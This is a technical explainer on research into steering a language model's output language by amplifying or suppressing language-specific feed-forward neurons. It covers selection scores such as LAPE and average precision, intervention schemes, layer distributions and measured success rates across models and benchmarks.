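# Steering a language model's output language through language-specific neurons, and the side effects

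## What are language-specific neurons, and what does it mean to steer with them?

A large language model handles dozens of languages with a single set of weights. Some of its neurons, the small computing units inside it, are active mostly while the model processes text in one language, and researchers call these language-specific neurons. Steering with them means changing their activity while the model runs in order to change the language of its output. For example, an experimenter might increase the activity of the neurons associated with French and check whether the model writes in French. Researchers identify these neurons by testing when they are active, which does not yet establish that the neurons help produce that language.

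Two studies started this line of work. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) searched Llama 2, BLOOM and several other open models for neurons that are active mainly for one or two languages. They then switched those neurons off and, in a smaller trial, increased their activity. In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) searched XGLM, BLOOM and Llama 2 for neurons that distinguish text in one language from text in five others, and overwrote their values while the models wrote freely or translated. The choice of models matters because XGLM and BLOOM were deliberately trained on a mix of many languages, whereas Llama 2's training text was about 90% English.

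### From one token to the next

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, describe a token's path through Llama 2, and other models of the same type (transformers) differ mainly in detail. The model first looks up a vector for each token of the prompt, 4,096 numbers long in the version with 7 billion parameters. This vector is the token's internal state; papers also call it the hidden state or the residual stream. Thirty-two layers then revise it in turn. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to what is already there:

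new state = old state + correction(states of this token and all earlier ones)

The correction comes from two components, attention and the feed-forward layer. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so an instruction to answer in French can affect the state of the token where the answer begins. The feed-forward layer then processes each token's state separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's state by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, each proportional to e raised to the logit. The software takes the most probable token, or draws one at random from the few most probable, appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

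Nothing in this loop fixes the language. An answer stays in French because French tokens keep scoring higher than tokens from other languages. The margin can be small, as *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) showed for Qwen3-8B on prompts meant to provoke language confusion. At points where a token from another language was a plausible candidate, that token was the most probable one 57% of the time, but a token in the right language was among the top three 99% of the time. A modest change to the logits may therefore be enough to steer the language. But the scores are computed again for every token, so a change that works at one token may fail a few words later.

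### The neuron as a formula

In its ordinary form, the feed-forward layer computes

FFN(h) = act(h W₁) W₂

where h is the internal state. Each column of W₁ is a pattern of the same length as h. Multiplying h by W₁ compares the state with every pattern and yields one number per pattern, high where the two match. The activation function, act, lets positive numbers through more or less intact and squeezes negative ones to zero or close to it. One column of W₁ together with the activation function makes one neuron, and the resulting number is its activation. W₂ holds one row for each neuron, a fixed output vector. The layer multiplies every output vector by its neuron's activation, sums the results, and adds the sum to the internal state. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) likened this to a memory in which the patterns are keys and the output vectors are the stored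 values.

Llama and many other recent models use a gated variant:

FFN(h) = (act(h W₁) ⊗ h W₃) W₂

The new matrix W₃ holds a second set of patterns, and ⊗ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry. Each neuron now makes two comparisons. The first, act(h W₁), works as a gate that lets almost nothing through when it is near zero. The second, h W₃, contributes both size and sign. W₂ does what it did before. (Many papers write W_gate, W_up and W_down for W₁, W₃ and W₂.) Tang and colleagues count a neuron as active when its gate exceeds zero, but the product of the gate and h W₃ scales the output vector. Because h W₃ can be negative, an "active" neuron may add its output vector to the state or subtract it.

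Researchers also differ in what they count as a neuron. Tang and colleagues use the narrow sense of the word, counting only feed-forward units, and give the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 about 352,000 neurons. Kojima and colleagues list 1.36 million for the same model, the figure you get by counting every output of every weight matrix in the layers, including attention. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, treat any single row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron. As a result, "1% of the neurons" in one of these papers is a different quantity from 1% in another.

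With the formula in hand, steering is easy to state. If an experimenter changes the number that scales a neuron's output vector from a to a′, the layer's output changes by (a′ − a) times that vector, and by nothing else. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) puts the intervention in this form:

new state = state + α · m · d

Here d is the neuron's output vector, m is the highest activation the neuron reached on a multilingual collection of texts, and α is a strength that the experimenter sets. Amplification means raising the activations of neurons for the target language, the one the experimenter wants the model to produce, either by overwriting them or by adding to them. Suppression means lowering the activations of a language's neurons, usually to zero. The change is known exactly at the layer where it is made, but the experimenter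 has to run the model to find its effect on the logits, because the neurons in every later layer respond to the altered state.

Steering is further complicated because a neuron may respond to more than one thing. Neurons that respond to only one are called monosemantic, and Wendler and colleagues cite earlier work that found such neurons for French and German in small models. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as Korean text and chemical formulas in a hypothetical case. Amplifying it would amplify everything it responds to, which is one suspected source of side effects. Polysemantic neurons are usually explained by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction spread over many neurons. These directions overlap a little, but this does little harm as long as few features are present at once. Sparse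 autoencoders are meant to separate the features by learning a much larger set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that the resulting features are "more nearly monosemantic than neurons" (Qian and Scherrer, 2026, *Language Defaults Before Content*).

### Reading, meaning, writing

Most work on neuron steering assumes that a model works in three stages: early layers turn the words of a particular language into a representation of meaning, middle layers work on meaning that languages largely share, and late layers turn the result into words of the output language. The best-known illustration comes from Wendler and colleagues, who asked Llama 2 to translate single words, such as the French "fleur" into Chinese, and applied the model's final scoring step to the states of intermediate layers. Neither the Chinese word nor the English "flower" had noticeable probability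 in the first half of the layers. The probability of "flower" rose sharply around the middle, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the English in the middle layers. Zhao and colleagues take it fairly literally and hold that the model solves the task in English. Wendler and colleagues favor the idea of an abstract concept space that lies closer to English than to other languages. Some languages also share less of their representation than others. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that in Llama 3 8B, five languages drew together toward the middle layers and separated again at the end, but Japanese and Korean never fully joined the rest.

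These are observations of internal states, which can contain information the model doesn't use, so Qian and Scherrer intervened. They took sentences that Gemma 3 4B, a model with 34 layers, translates well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the internal state of the last prompt token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. When the good run was a translation into English, copying at layers 15 to 16 switched the output to English. The state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, so the signal carried the language but no content. Content transferred at layer 17: on a multiple-choice reading test, copying the state from the same question in a language the model handles better gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while copying from a different question left accuracy at chance. The model settled on a specific target language other than English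 only around layer 24. Two other models showed the same order at different depths.

The middle layers still carry information about which language a text is in. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, ran 400,000 parliamentary sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French through Llama 3.2 1B and averaged the internal states over each sentence. Even at layer 8 of 16, at least 98% of the sentences were closest to the average for their own language. This is compatible with the causal result, since a middle layer can hold both shared meaning and information about the language, and detecting that information does not show that the output depends on it. For steering, this means that a neuron that fires on French may be involved in reading French, writing it, or only keeping track of it.

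### Why steer at all

The practical reason to steer is that models sometimes answer in the wrong language. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) named this problem language confusion and distinguished three degrees of it: an entire response in the wrong language, single lines, and stray words. The paper reserves "code-switching" for bilingual speakers' natural alternation between languages, although the term is also used for a model's unwanted switching. Mixed-script output is a separate problem, in which text combines writing systems where a writer would use one, sometimes within a single word. A Korean answer with Ukrainian words in it, an example from *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), shows both problems. Spanish words in a Portuguese answer are language confusion without mixed scripts, and a Japanese sentence containing the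 Latin letters "AI" is normal.

The measured rate of language confusion depends on whether English words count as confusion. Choo and colleagues tested four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, and found that 96.7% of responses were free of confusion when English words were allowed, but only 63.3% when they weren't. Larger commercial models do better. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models mostly wrote short texts in the requested language, but were much less reliable in long texts in languages with little training data. The paper also estimates that ChatGPT gives more than 40 million wrong-language replies a day, based on two billion daily queries and the failure rate of the older GPT-4o on a benchmark. Everyday queries may well fail less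 often than benchmark prompts.

It also matters whether the steered model is a base model, which has only learned to continue text, or an instruction-tuned model, which has been trained further to answer requests. Marchisio and colleagues compared the two kinds in six languages, including Arabic and Korean, by measuring the share of responses in which every line was in the right language. Llama 2 70B fell from 98.5% as a base model to 6.0% after tuning, which they attribute to tuning data centred on English. Command R, a model from the company Cohere, rose from 85.9% to 99.6%. A base model can score well on this measure without answering the request. The base version of Command R, for example, often translated a request instead of fulfilling it. Tang and colleagues worked mainly with base models to exclude the effects of later training, so their results may not apply to a chatbot.

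### The measures

Studies usually check whether steering worked by running the output through fastText, a small program that predicts a text's language and gives a probability for the prediction. Kojima and colleagues count a text as being in the target language when that probability exceeds 0.5. The tool is less reliable on short passages, and Marchisio and colleagues apply it only to lines of more than four words. Qian and Scherrer also count letters that only one of two related languages uses, such as the Norwegian ø and the Swedish ö. A single label for a whole text can also hide a lot of language mixing.

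The other measures concern quality:

- Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token of a text; lower values mean that the text surprised the model less.
- BLEU scores translations by the short word sequences, normally one to four words long, that they share with reference translations, with a penalty for brevity. It suits whole test sets better than single sentences.
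- ROUGE-L, common for summaries, uses the longest series of words that output and reference have in the same order, gaps allowed.
- Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference answer, usually after removing differences in capitals and punctuation.
- F1, in question answering, gives partial credit: it is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words found in the reference and the share of the reference's words found in the answer.

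The last four compare wording, so a correct answer in the wrong language can score close to zero. A lower score after steering may therefore reflect lost knowledge or only a change of language.

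## How are the neurons chosen and amplified?

To get French output, an experimenter has to decide which of a model's several hundred thousand neurons to change and what values to give them. Experimenters usually run ordinary text in several languages through the model, record every neuron's activation, and pick the neurons that behave differently on French. The new values often come from the same recordings. Researchers disagree about what counts as behaving differently, so they pick different neurons.

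### LAPE: how often a neuron fires

Most steering studies use language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, which Tang and colleagues introduced. They fed each model Wikipedia text in up to seven languages, 100 million tokens per language, and counted a neuron as firing on a token when its gate was above zero. This gives a firing probability for each language k:

p_k = (tokens of language k on which the neuron fires) ÷ (all tokens of language k)

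The probabilities for the L languages need not add up to 1, so the next step divides each by their sum:

q_k = p_k ÷ (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_L)

LAPE is the entropy of the resulting shares:

LAPE = −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + … + q_L log q_L)

The score ranges from 0, for a neuron that fires in only one language, to log L, for a neuron that fires equally often in all L languages.

Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of French tokens and on 2% of the tokens in each of English, Chinese and Indonesian. Dividing each probability by their sum, 0.66, gives 0.909 for French and 0.030 for each of the others. French contributes 0.087 to the entropy and the other languages 0.106 each, for a total of about 0.40 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). The maximum for four languages is 1.39. A neuron that fired equally often in two of the languages and never in the other two would score 0.69, so a neuron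 that scores 0.40 already behaves much like a one-language neuron.

Dividing by the sum discards the overall level of activity, so a neuron that fires on only 0.6% of French tokens and 0.02% of the rest also scores 0.40. Tang and colleagues therefore added an activity threshold. They pooled the firing probabilities of all neurons in all languages and took the 95th percentile, which was 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. A neuron has to exceed that value in at least one language. Among the neurons that do, the experimenter keeps those with the lowest LAPE scores, up to 1% of all neurons in the model, and assigns each to every language in which it exceeds the threshold. The neuron in the earlier example passes at 0.60 and is assigned to French.

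This order, activity first and entropy second, follows *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025), which applied LAPE to newer models and 21 languages. Tang and colleagues describe the 1% cut first, but they ended up with about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons. That is a full 1%, which makes sense only if they applied the activity threshold before the cut.

The number of neurons selected varies widely between languages. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, Tang and colleagues found 836 neurons for English and between 4,980 and 6,154 for each of the other six languages. Gurgurov and colleagues, keeping 5% of the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, found 5,687 for Tibetan, 1,786 for French and 151 for English. Because the 5% is a share of the whole model, not of each language's neurons, an experimenter who uses it changes nearly 38 times as many neurons to produce Tibetan as to produce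 English. Tang and colleagues suspect that a model needs fewer dedicated neurons for its dominant language. LAPE may also miss many English neurons, a possibility that later work investigated.

Tang and colleagues compared LAPE, which uses how often each neuron fires, with several other selection methods on Llama 2 7B. For each method, they set the selected neurons to zero and measured how much the perplexity of each language rose. With LAPE, perplexity rose mostly in the language whose neurons were zeroed. When they computed the entropy from mean activations instead of firing probabilities, other languages were affected too. For example, zeroing the Indonesian neurons also raised perplexity in Spanish. Selecting every neuron that fires on more than 95% of a language's tokens produced no clear pattern. These results are decent evidence that LAPE finds neurons a language depends on, but weaker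 evidence that activating those neurons steers the output, because a model can need a neuron to write French without writing French whenever that neuron is active.

Later researchers mostly kept the two cut-offs and changed everything else. In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) applied the same cut-offs to three other model families (Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs), using 30,000 words of text per language instead of 100 million tokens.

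### The AP score: a neuron as a classifier

Kojima and colleagues took 500 short texts in each of six languages and averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in each text. They used the average because they wanted neurons that stay active throughout a text. The method they adapted, which was built to find neurons for single words, used the maximum.

To find French neurons, the researchers labelled the 500 French texts positive and the other 2,500 negative, and treated each neuron as a classifier. They scored each neuron by its average precision (AP), which measures how close the French texts are to the top when all 3,000 texts are sorted by the neuron's mean activation, highest first. For each French text in the list, one calculates what share of the texts up to and including that one are French. AP is the average of those shares. For example, if there are only two French texts and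 they rank first and third, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the AP is about 0.83.

With 500 French texts among 3,000, a neuron that detects French perfectly has an AP score of 1, and one whose activation doesn't depend on language scores about 0.17, the proportion of French texts. A neuron that ranks every French text last scores about 0.09, but it also separates French perfectly, because its activation drops when the text is French. Kojima and colleagues therefore kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest AP scores and the 1,000 with the lowest, whereas the original method kept only the highest.

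They checked the choice by overwriting one group or both while the models generated text without a prompt. In BLOOM with 1.7 billion parameters, the average share of texts in the target language rose from 12.3% to 55.0% with the top group, 59.5% with the bottom group and 92.7% with both. Neurons that are less active on a language can evidently matter as much for steering as those that are more active. Some languages depended almost entirely on one group. Overwriting the top neurons for Chinese produced Chinese text 1% of the time, while overwriting the bottom neurons produced it 89% of the time. In the smallest XGLM model, the top group accounted for most of the effect, and in Llama 2 7B neither group had much effect alone.

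Kojima and colleagues also varied the number of neurons in each group. Larger groups generally produced more text in the target language, up to somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 neurons. Beyond that, the text deteriorated and finally collapsed, and the language classifier no longer classified it as the target language.

### Later scores

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, raised two objections to LAPE. It treats all negative activations as silence, although they may carry information. And it depends on which languages the experimenter includes: a neuron that fires on both Spanish and Portuguese looks specific to Spanish if nobody fed the model any Portuguese. Their alternative scores a neuron for one language at a time, by how often its activation exceeds the 90th percentile of activations in that language. They then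 take the highest-scoring neurons. (As printed, the formula uses the percentile of the neuron's own activations, which every neuron would exceed 10% of the time. The accompanying text refers to the overall distribution, and only that reading allows a ranking.)

The new score doesn't depend on the language set, but because it never compares languages, a neuron that is highly active on all text ranks high for every language. In Llama 3.1, the 90th percentile lay between 0.14 and 0.17 in the five languages that Mondal and colleagues measured, so negative activations still count as inactive, as do weakly positive ones. The neurons it selected hardly overlapped with LAPE's.

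*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) takes the objection about negative values further by comparing whole distributions of activations. For two languages k and k′, with activation densities f_k and f_k′, it computes

overlap(k, k′) = ∫ min(f_k(v), f_k′(v)) dv

which is 1 if the neuron behaves identically in both languages and 0 if its activations never coincide. The method then splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible. If that overlap is small enough, the neuron counts as specific to the languages in the smaller group. This catches neurons that LAPE cannot see. A neuron that is positive on every token but far higher on French has the same firing probability everywhere, and so the maximum entropy.

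In Llama 3.1 8B, LAPE assigned 4,587 neurons to single languages and the overlap score assigned 2,972, but only 989 neurons were in both sets. Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean over the other languages did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the intended language for neurons chosen by the overlap score as for those chosen by LAPE. The 989 shared neurons were the most selective, since replacing their activations did the most damage to the intended language relative to the other languages. Most of the English neurons found by the overlap score had a negative mean activation on English text, which supports the suspicion that LAPE's short English lists reflect how it counts activations.

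The same paper describes a simpler revision by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who subtract a multiple of the neuron's highest firing probability from the entropy, so that a very active neuron gains rank gradually instead of having to clear a threshold. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) don't use activation statistics. They disable neurons and select those whose removal harms performance in one language in particular, on the grounds that a neuron may be more active for a language without being important to it.

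### Setting the new values

After selecting the neurons, the experimenter has to choose which value in each neuron to change and what to set it to. Most studies change the gate, the value LAPE uses to measure how often a neuron fires. But the effect of raising the gate also depends on h W₃, whose sign can differ from token to token, so the same amplification can push the hidden state in opposite directions on two neighbouring tokens. Selecting neurons by the product of the gate and h W₃ would take this sign into account, but *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* showed that LAPE works badly on the product. The product is positive about half the time in every language, so firing probabilities no longer distinguish languages.

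The simplest intervention replaces each selected neuron's activation with a value typical of the target language. Tang and colleagues raised neurons to their mean activation in that language, and Kojima and colleagues used the median of the 500 text averages. Rahmanisa and colleagues tried the median and the maximum over sentence averages. They also tried two schemes that don't use the recordings, either replacing the neuron's activation with its highest activation in the sentence the model is processing or adding that value to it. Gurgurov and colleagues added the language's mean to the existing activation.

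Imagine a neuron with activations of 0.1, 2.0 and 0.0 on three successive tokens, and a mean of 1.2 in the target language:

| Intervention | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Overwrite with the language's mean | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Add the language's mean | 1.3 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Overwrite with the sentence's maximum | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Add the sentence's maximum | 2.1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

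Overwriting erases the differences in the neuron's activation between tokens. Overwriting with the mean even lowers the activation on token 2 from 2.0 to 1.2, although the goal was to raise it. Adding preserves the differences, so token 2 stays 1.9 above token 1. If the neuron responded to something about the second word besides its language, later layers can still use that information. But adding can push a neuron to values it rarely or never reaches on natural text, such as the 3.2 here.

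The schemes based on the current sentence are weak because a Tamil neuron is likely to be nearly inactive while the model reads Indonesian. Its maximum in that sentence is then tiny, and adding that value to the neuron's activation, or replacing the activation with it, changes almost nothing. The results of Rahmanisa and colleagues fit this explanation. They gave the models factual sentences to complete and checked whether the answer in the target language gained probability relative to the answer in the original language. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, going from Indonesian to Tamil, it did so in 100% of cases with the maximum over recorded sentences and in 1% with the maximum of the current sentence. Over all models and language pairs, the recorded maximum and median succeeded in 92% and 91% of cases, significantly more than the schemes that used the current sentence. The test is lenient,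 because it counts any shift toward the target language as a success, even if the model would still have answered in the original one.

More recent methods make the strength of the intervention adjustable. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering between 32 languages, multiplies the target language's mean activation by a factor α before adding it to the current activation or replacing the activation with it. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) uses a similar factor when it adds to LAPE neurons, but chooses the factor under constraints meant to limit side effects rather than to maximize the rate of language switching.

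### Suppressing the source language as well

An experimenter can also lower the activations of neurons specific to the prompt's language. To get Llama 2 to answer a Spanish question in Chinese, Tang and colleagues switched off the Spanish neurons and amplified the Chinese ones. Experimenters usually set the activations to zero, but that may not silence the neurons, so Mondal and colleagues also tried low percentiles of each neuron's activations. In one experiment, Gurgurov and colleagues had to lower the activations to −1 in Llama 3.1 and −2.5 in Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, to get the effect they wanted. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* instead sets the prompt-language neurons to their mean activation over the other languages and the target-language neurons to their mean in the target language, which keeps both within their usual range.

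Gurgurov and colleagues compared the main schemes directly. They asked the base version of Llama 3.1 8B six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in 21 languages, steered each answer toward a chosen language, and let fastText decide whether the model had used it. Besides adding and overwriting with the mean, they tested mean-difference vectors, which add the target language's mean minus the mean over the other 20 languages. The percentages are the shares of answers in the target language:

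| Scheme | Top 1%, target only | Top 1%, source suppressed too | Top 5%, target only | Top 5%, source suppressed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the mean | 30.5 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.4 |
| Overwriting with the mean | 23.1 | 35.7 | 32.8 | 42.8 |
| Mean-difference vectors | 28.5 | 40.5 | 37.5 | 51.2 |

Adding outperformed overwriting in every column. With 5% of the neurons changed, the difference was 11 to 13 percentage points, and suppressing the source language improved results by a similar 10 to 14 points. *CLaS-Bench* later found that combining suppression with amplification also helped on the instruction-tuned version of the model, and that changing 5% of the neurons worked slightly better than changing 1%. When Gurgurov and colleagues also suppressed the source language, overwriting stopped improving beyond 3% of the neurons, whereas adding kept improving.

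They think adding works better because it disturbs the model less. That is plausible. If each further overwritten neuron removed some useful information, that would explain why the results for overwriting stalled. But adding the mean also pushes harder when a neuron is already above zero, since it leaves the neuron above the mean and overwriting does not. The test had no separate setting for strength, so part of the 13-point gap may come from a stronger push. The same doubt applies to the mean-difference vectors, which on any one neuron differ from adding the mean only in the size of the number added. All these results come from only six very short questions, though those questions produced many answers.

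Rahmanisa and colleagues found a different pattern, in which the best schemes overwrote activations and the worst amplifying scheme added to them. This may be because the value they added was the neuron's maximum in the current sentence, which is nearly zero for an inactive neuron. They did not try adding a value recorded on the target language, and Gurgurov and colleagues did not try overwriting with a maximum. Together, the two studies suggest that the value should come from text in the target language. Neither shows whether adding still works better than overwriting when both interventions are equally strong.

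### Where the neurons are

In the Llama 2 models, LAPE neurons cluster at both ends of the network. In the 70-billion-parameter version, which has 80 layers, Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 language-specific neurons in the second layer, around 100 in each of layers 5 to 47, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four. They took this as support for the three-stage view of how models handle languages. Kojima and colleagues found a similar pattern with the AP score. The highest- and lowest-ranked neurons lay mostly in the first and last few layers, and the middle-ranked neurons lay in the middle layers.

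BLOOM 7B was an exception even in 2024. Tang and colleagues found no language-specific neurons in its first four layers, and nearly nine-tenths of their neuron-to-language assignments fell in the last five of its 30 layers. Kojima and colleagues did report an early cluster for BLOOM, but in smaller versions of the model and with a score that also covers the attention components. The neurons' apparent location therefore depends partly on the method used to find them.

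Language-specific neurons are distributed across the layers of newer models much as they are in BLOOM. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found most of them in layers 17 to 28, with a peak at 27 and 28, and few before layer 16. The distribution was similar in Mistral Nemo and in two sizes of Aya Expanse, a multilingual model. *CLaS-Bench* reports that most are in layers 24 to 28 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, and *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds them concentrated in late layers for 12 languages in Mistral Nemo and Aya Expanse 8B.

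The change must come mainly from the models rather than the choice of languages, because Mondal and colleagues ran LAPE on Llama 3.1 with the same seven languages as Tang and colleagues, also on Wikipedia text. In Llama 2 7B, the first of 32 layers had 1,144 assignments of neurons to languages, and no later layer had more than 316. In Llama 3.1 8B, which also has 32 layers, the first layer had 39 and the 29th had 942. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the cause is architecture or the mix of training data, but none of these studies varied one while holding the other fixed.

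Further training can also move the neurons. *PolyFact* (2026) trained OLMo 2 7B to recall facts consistently across languages. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, left the neurons' distribution almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, increased the number of English neurons, shifted neurons for Latin-script languages to earlier layers, and concentrated neurons for languages such as Arabic and Japanese in later layers. Anyone steering a fine-tuned model should therefore select the neurons again on that model instead of reusing the base model's list.

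Changing neurons in a late layer, such as layer 27 of 32, leaves only a few layers to process the change before the model scores the next token. The change therefore affects the choice of words more than the reading of the prompt, which suits the goal of changing the output language. But the model also has few layers left in which to correct its internal state if the change disrupts it.

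## How reliably does amplification change the output language?

Amplifying a language's neurons can raise the share of text in that language above 90%, or barely change it. Much of the difference comes from the prompt. In the easiest tests there is no prompt, so nothing in the input favours another language. In the most realistic tests, a chat model already has an instruction to use the target language, and steering has to fix the cases where the model doesn't follow it.

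### Writing without a prompt

Kojima and colleagues started each model from nothing but the marker that opens every text. For each language they let the model write 100 texts, drawing each token at random from the more probable ones. They overwrote both groups of AP neurons, 2,000 in all. The table gives the percentage of texts in the target language, averaged over all six languages and over the five other than English:

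| Model | All six, before | All six, after | Without English, before | Without English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM, 564 million parameters | 9.3 | 88.3 | 3.2 | 88.2 |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 12.3 | 92.7 | 7.4 | 93.6 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 14.5 | 35.7 | 0.8 | 25.0 |

The six-language average for Llama 2 is misleading because the model already wrote English 83% of the time before steering. In the other five languages, it reached between 7% (French) and 50% (Chinese).

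Each of these languages made up only 0.1% to 0.2% of Llama 2's training text. Limited exposure can't be the whole explanation, because steering made BLOOM write German 86% of the time and Japanese 97% of the time, although neither language was officially in its training data. Kojima and colleagues suspect that small amounts were mixed in with the text in other languages. The size of the intervention may also matter, since 2,000 neurons are 0.9% of the neurons in this XGLM model, 0.5% of those in BLOOM and only 0.15% of those in Llama 2.

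### Translating into an unnamed language

The same researchers then asked the models to translate English sentences into "a target language", without naming one. On 100 sentences, steering raised the average share of output in the language the researchers intended from 1% to 67% in Llama 2 7B, from 6% to 41% in Llama 2 13B, from 0% to 20% in BLOOM, and from 0% to 8% in XGLM.

The models that were easiest to steer without a prompt were therefore the hardest to steer here, probably because they couldn't do the task. XGLM tended to write the word "Deutsch" when the researchers amplified its German neurons, and BLOOM often repeated the English sentence or wrote something unrelated. Llama 2 could translate, and the instruction already called for another language, so steering only had to determine which one. Its results still varied a lot between languages. The 13-billion-parameter version wrote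 Chinese in 93% of cases and Spanish in 14%.

The two tests also used different methods to pick tokens. The first test drew them at random, while the translation test always took the most probable token (greedy decoding). A target-language token ranked second could therefore appear only in the first test.

### Answering in the language of the question

Tang and colleagues tried to fix an existing fault. The base version of Llama 2 70B often answers a question in a different language from the one in which it was asked. They amplified the neurons of the question's language and measured the share of answers in that language:

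| Language | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 40 | 99 |
| Vietnamese | 60 | 97 |
| French | 73 | 90 |
| Japanese | 79 | 100 |
| Spanish | 81 | 93 |
| Chinese | 87 | 99 |

The average rose from 70% to 96%, the best result of any study on a practical problem. But the prompt was already in the target language, so steering reinforced the prompt. Answering in a different language from the question is harder, and Tang and colleagues gave only one example of it, a Spanish question with a Chinese answer. The model was also a base model, and the prompt didn't specify the language of the answer.

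### The Language Steering Shift

The highest success rates in the literature come from Rahmanisa and colleagues, whose sentence-completion test doesn't require the model to write anything. For a sentence such as "Dublin is the capital city of", they read off the probability of the answer in the source language k and in the target language l, and compute

δ = log p(answer in l) − log p(answer in k)

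once with steering and once without. The Language Steering Shift is the share of sentences for which δ is higher with steering.

Suppose the model gives the English answer a probability of 0.60 and the Chinese answer 0.0001. With natural logarithms, δ is −8.70. Steering changes the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.0002, so δ rises to −7.92 and the sentence counts as a success. The English answer is still 2,750 times as probable as the Chinese one, and the model would almost certainly write it.

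For prompts in Indonesian, the two best schemes (overwriting with the recorded maximum or median) score between 88% and 92% on average, depending on the model. These averages are slightly too low. They match the individual scores for the 14 target languages only if the total is divided by 15, presumably because Indonesian itself was counted as a zero. Dividing by 14 gives 95% to 99%. Most languages score 100% or close to it, and the main exception is Malay, which closely resembles Indonesian.

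This high score is less impressive because suppression did not score near zero. Setting the target language's neurons to zero still produced a shift toward that language in 44% to 45% of cases, averaged over 14 languages, and in Gemma 2 2B zeroing the English neurons shifted every sentence toward English. This is possibly because these models' activation functions turn negative inputs into slightly negative activations, so setting an inactive neuron to zero raises it a little. Replacing the activations with a low value, the 10th percentile, reduced the average to between 10% and 19%. The test therefore distinguishes amplification from real suppression, but it also registers very small changes to the neurons.

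The translations in the same study show how little the score can reveal about the text a model writes. Gemma 2 2B scored 100% for both French and Thai. Rahmanisa and colleagues then had it translate from English with a prompt that named no language. Amplifying the French neurons raised BLEU from 0.76 to 9.08, while amplifying the Thai neurons raised it from 0.45 to 0.51. When the prompt named Thai, the unsteered model reached 8.38, so it was able to translate into Thai. BLEU can't tell whether the steered model failed to write Thai or wrote it badly, but in neither case did a perfect Language Steering Shift produce usable Thai. (The two tests started from different languages, Indonesian and English, which may account for part of the gap.)

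### Asking in one language, answering in another

Gurgurov and colleagues tested amplification by having the base Llama 3.1 8B write answers, and the best scheme produced the target language 55% of the time. The scheme worked better for Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German, and was inconsistent for languages that probably had little training text. They suggest that the model's representations of such languages are weaker or less distinct.

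*CLaS-Bench* allows a closer look, because it gives separate rates for 32 target languages. Its 70 open-ended questions, such as a request to explain the basics of quantum computing, exist in all 32 languages, which makes 2,240 answers per target language. The table compares the share of answers in the target language when the researchers steered LAPE neurons with the share when they instead added an English instruction such as "Respond in German". Both models are instruction-tuned:

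| Target language | Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction | Aya Expanse 8B, neurons | Aya Expanse 8B, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.5 | 3.7 | 100.0 | 89.1 |
| Ukrainian | 98.7 | 52.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| French | 96.6 | 51.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Kazakh | 71.4 | 75.2 | 1.2 | 69.1 |
| Norwegian | 56.9 | 47.6 | 85.1 | 99.5 |
| Swahili | 49.3 | 95.8 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| Danish | 38.2 | 69.0 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
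| Georgian | 31.3 | 91.9 | 62.0 | 98.2 |
| Maltese | 12.9 | 94.8 | 78.6 | 93.5 |
| Tibetan | 4.2 | 64.6 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| Average of all 32 | 80.2 | 54.8 | 91.3 | 94.7 |

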